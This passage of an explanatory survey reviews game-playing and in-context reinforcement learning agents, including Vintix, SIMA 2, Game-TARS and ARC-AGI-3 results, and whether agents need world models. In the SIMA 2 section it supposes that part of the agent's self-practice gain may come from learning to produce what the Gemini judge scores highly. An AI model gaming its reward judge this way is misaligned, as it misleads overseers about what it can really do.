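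*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) describes an agent that compresses older steps into a small set of tokens. In one test, the agent pulled the arms of a slot machine 50 times, took a series of meaningless steps, then returned to the same machine. An agent with a short window lost what it had learned and had to start again. The agent with compressed memory retained it through 200 meaningless steps, although training had included only 50. The other tests used grid worlds and simulated robot arms, so the paper does not show that the method works in long games.

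### Scaling to hundreds of tasks

*Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) applied Algorithm Distillation to 87 tasks in robotics and industrial control. The researchers mixed random noise into the actions of trained players and gradually reduced it to imitate learning, instead of recording real learners. The resulting agent improved during play until it nearly matched the trained players on the training tasks. It also adapted to changes in gravity but could not yet handle substantially new tasks.

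Its successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), has 928 million parameters and was trained on 209 tasks, including driving and heating buildings. The training method also changed. The network receives a shuffled set of past steps and a new observation, and learns to predict the action an expert would take. Unlike Algorithm Distillation, this method requires an expert's action for every training example.

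The team tested the agent on 46 tasks left out of training, with 2,500 steps of expert play in the context. It reached 102% of the expert's score in the driving tasks, 100% in one group of control problems, and 92% and 78% in two groups about energy use in buildings. With an empty context, it did about as well in eight of the ten groups but worse in the other two, which involve robot arms and hands. The team concludes that the agent's ability to explore is still limited.

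These results are much stronger than those of Gato, which failed to learn new tasks from a prompt. But each unseen task belongs to a group that was included in training. The network has separate input and output layers for each kind of observation and action, so it can't work in an entirely new kind of environment without further training.

### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

SIMA 2 tests whether a language model's general knowledge helps in unfamiliar games. The agent first learned from human play in several 3D games, ordinary Gemini data, and a smaller set of examples to which Gemini had added written reasoning. It then trained with reinforcement learning, but only in the training games. Like VPT, it receives images and controls the keyboard and mouse, but it also follows instructions in natural language.

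In its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA, which was not built on Gemini, and came close to experienced human players. The SIMA Team also tested it on Minecraft and ASKA, which were left out of its training on play. Gemini's training data would have included text and pictures of Minecraft, so ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, is the better test of an unfamiliar game.

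SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in both ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it sometimes succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for the first SIMA. The tasks were also hard for people new to these games, who succeeded on their first attempts in about 32% of a selection of ASKA tasks and 19% of a selection of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team warns against comparing people directly with the agent, because people often ran out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

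The agent then practised in ASKA without human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts. SIMA 2 initially earned passing scores on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually passed them all. Since the same kind of judge provided the training rewards and the final scores, some of this gain may come from learning to produce what the judge scores highly. A separate test, in which a person gave the instructions, is more convincing. The practised agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2 had.

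### Game-TARS and transfer between games

Game-TARS had trained on Minecraft, so its results there show skill at new tasks in a known game. It succeeded in 72% of exploration tasks, compared with 42% for the best earlier agents in the comparison, 55% of crafting tasks, compared with 37%, and 66% of combat tasks, compared with 32%.

The ByteDance team also measured how much the other training data contributed. The success rate in Minecraft was 42% with a smaller dataset, 65% after adding 200 billion tokens from other games, and 72% after adding general images, text and recorded tool use. This is better evidence of transfer than Gato provided, although the last step doesn't show whether the tool use or the general images and text helped.

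The team compared Game-TARS on four unseen, simple browser games with people who had never played them. Game-TARS beat the people in a jumping game and a flying game, and came close in the other two. The comparison uses the agent's best result from at least five runs, and the games paused while it computed its next action. In the shooter Doom, it outscored GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on almost every map. Those general models from 2025 had no comparable training on games, while Game-TARS had practised on other shooters.

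### Frontier models and games without rules

More recent tests use games whose rules the agent isn't given. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent acts on a grid of coloured cells and has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finishing in as few actions as a first-time human player. *Twin* (2026) reports that a frontier model scored 7.8% when it played directly and 61.1% inside a coding harness, a program that lets it write and run code between moves. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that another agent, built on Claude Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

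*DiG-bench* introduces 70 games in which players must experiment to discover the rules. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. The weakest model tested, Qwen 3.6 27B, beat one game. Gemini beat 18 games without the rules and 69 with them, so the hard part for it was discovering the rules.

Results are weaker when the model can't react during play. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested 13 models by having each write a complete program to play each of 16 games. The average score was only 0.155, which the paper attributes more to trouble turning partial information into good decisions than to trouble recognising what is on the screen. Many of the models were smaller or cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4 Mini, so the average understates what the best models can do.

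### Can an agent do without a world model?

Gato and similar agents could suggest that an agent can pursue goals capably without an explicit world model or planning. Nando de Freitas came close to this view in his 2022 argument about scale. A year earlier, Ortega and colleagues, including de Freitas, had described and then rejected a more precise version of it. In that version, if a network can quickly infer what an expert is doing and predict the expert's next action, then following its predictions might produce a general, adaptive agent without any reward maximisation.

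The strongest version of the argument is that neither a component that predicts the next observation nor a search procedure can be necessary, because designers built these agents without either, and the agents already complete hundreds of tasks, reach human level in many Atari games and control real robots.

These agents are designed without a planning procedure, but that doesn't establish what their networks learned. Leela's policy network represents future moves without running a search, and the theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent must have learned an approximate world model. Planning can also enter through the training data, as when Gato copied Atari-playing agents that had looked ahead during their own training.

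The premise about capability holds mainly for familiar tasks. Gato needed further training to learn new ones, and VPT rarely completed long Minecraft tasks through imitation alone. In *DiG-bench*, supplying the rules raised Gemini's wins from 18 to 69, so success in new games depended mostly on knowing how they worked. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that an agent trained on good recordings of a task can often perform it without a separate world model or search.

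Even this narrower conclusion is little evidence about language-model agents, which have learned to predict descriptions of outcomes and can compare options in writing. The jump from 7.8% to 61.1% in ARC-AGI-3 suggests that testing ideas in code helps them. But a coding harness also lets a model keep notes and do exact calculations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from an explicit world model.

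### How much can prediction achieve alone?

The opposite inference is that these agents' narrow competence shows how little prediction can achieve. A direct test by the SIMA Team supports part of this. Without training on recorded play, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in SIMA 2's training games and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. The team concludes that skilled action in 3D worlds does not emerge from current pretraining on language and images. Yann LeCun objected to Gato on broader grounds, arguing that machines must also learn to predict consequences and plan.

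Gato learned from hundreds of tasks, NitroGen from 40,000 hours of video, and Gemini from far more text than any person could read, yet none of them could reliably play an unfamiliar game without further training. These results make a serious case that general skill requires something besides learning to predict, such as practice, rewards or planning.

The SIMA Team's figures support the premise that predicting text and images did not teach those models to control a game. They don't rule out teaching control through prediction, since the first stage of SIMA 2's additional training was next-token prediction on human play. Game-TARS is stronger evidence that prediction can teach control, because it beat newcomers in two unseen browser games even though none of the training stages its developers describe rewards it for winning.

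Algorithm Distillation weakens the other premise, that agents such as Gato show how much prediction can achieve. Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the same objective on recordings of experts and on recordings of learners. The network trained on experts mostly failed to improve during play, while the one trained on learners explored and improved without any change to its weights. Some of the narrowness of earlier agents therefore comes from recordings that show no learning and from short context windows.

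A version of the pessimistic claim still holds for recordings of experts. If the experts knew something that the recordings leave out, no amount of data removes the network's self-delusion. The success of frontier models doesn't refute this, because developers also train them on the results of their own actions.
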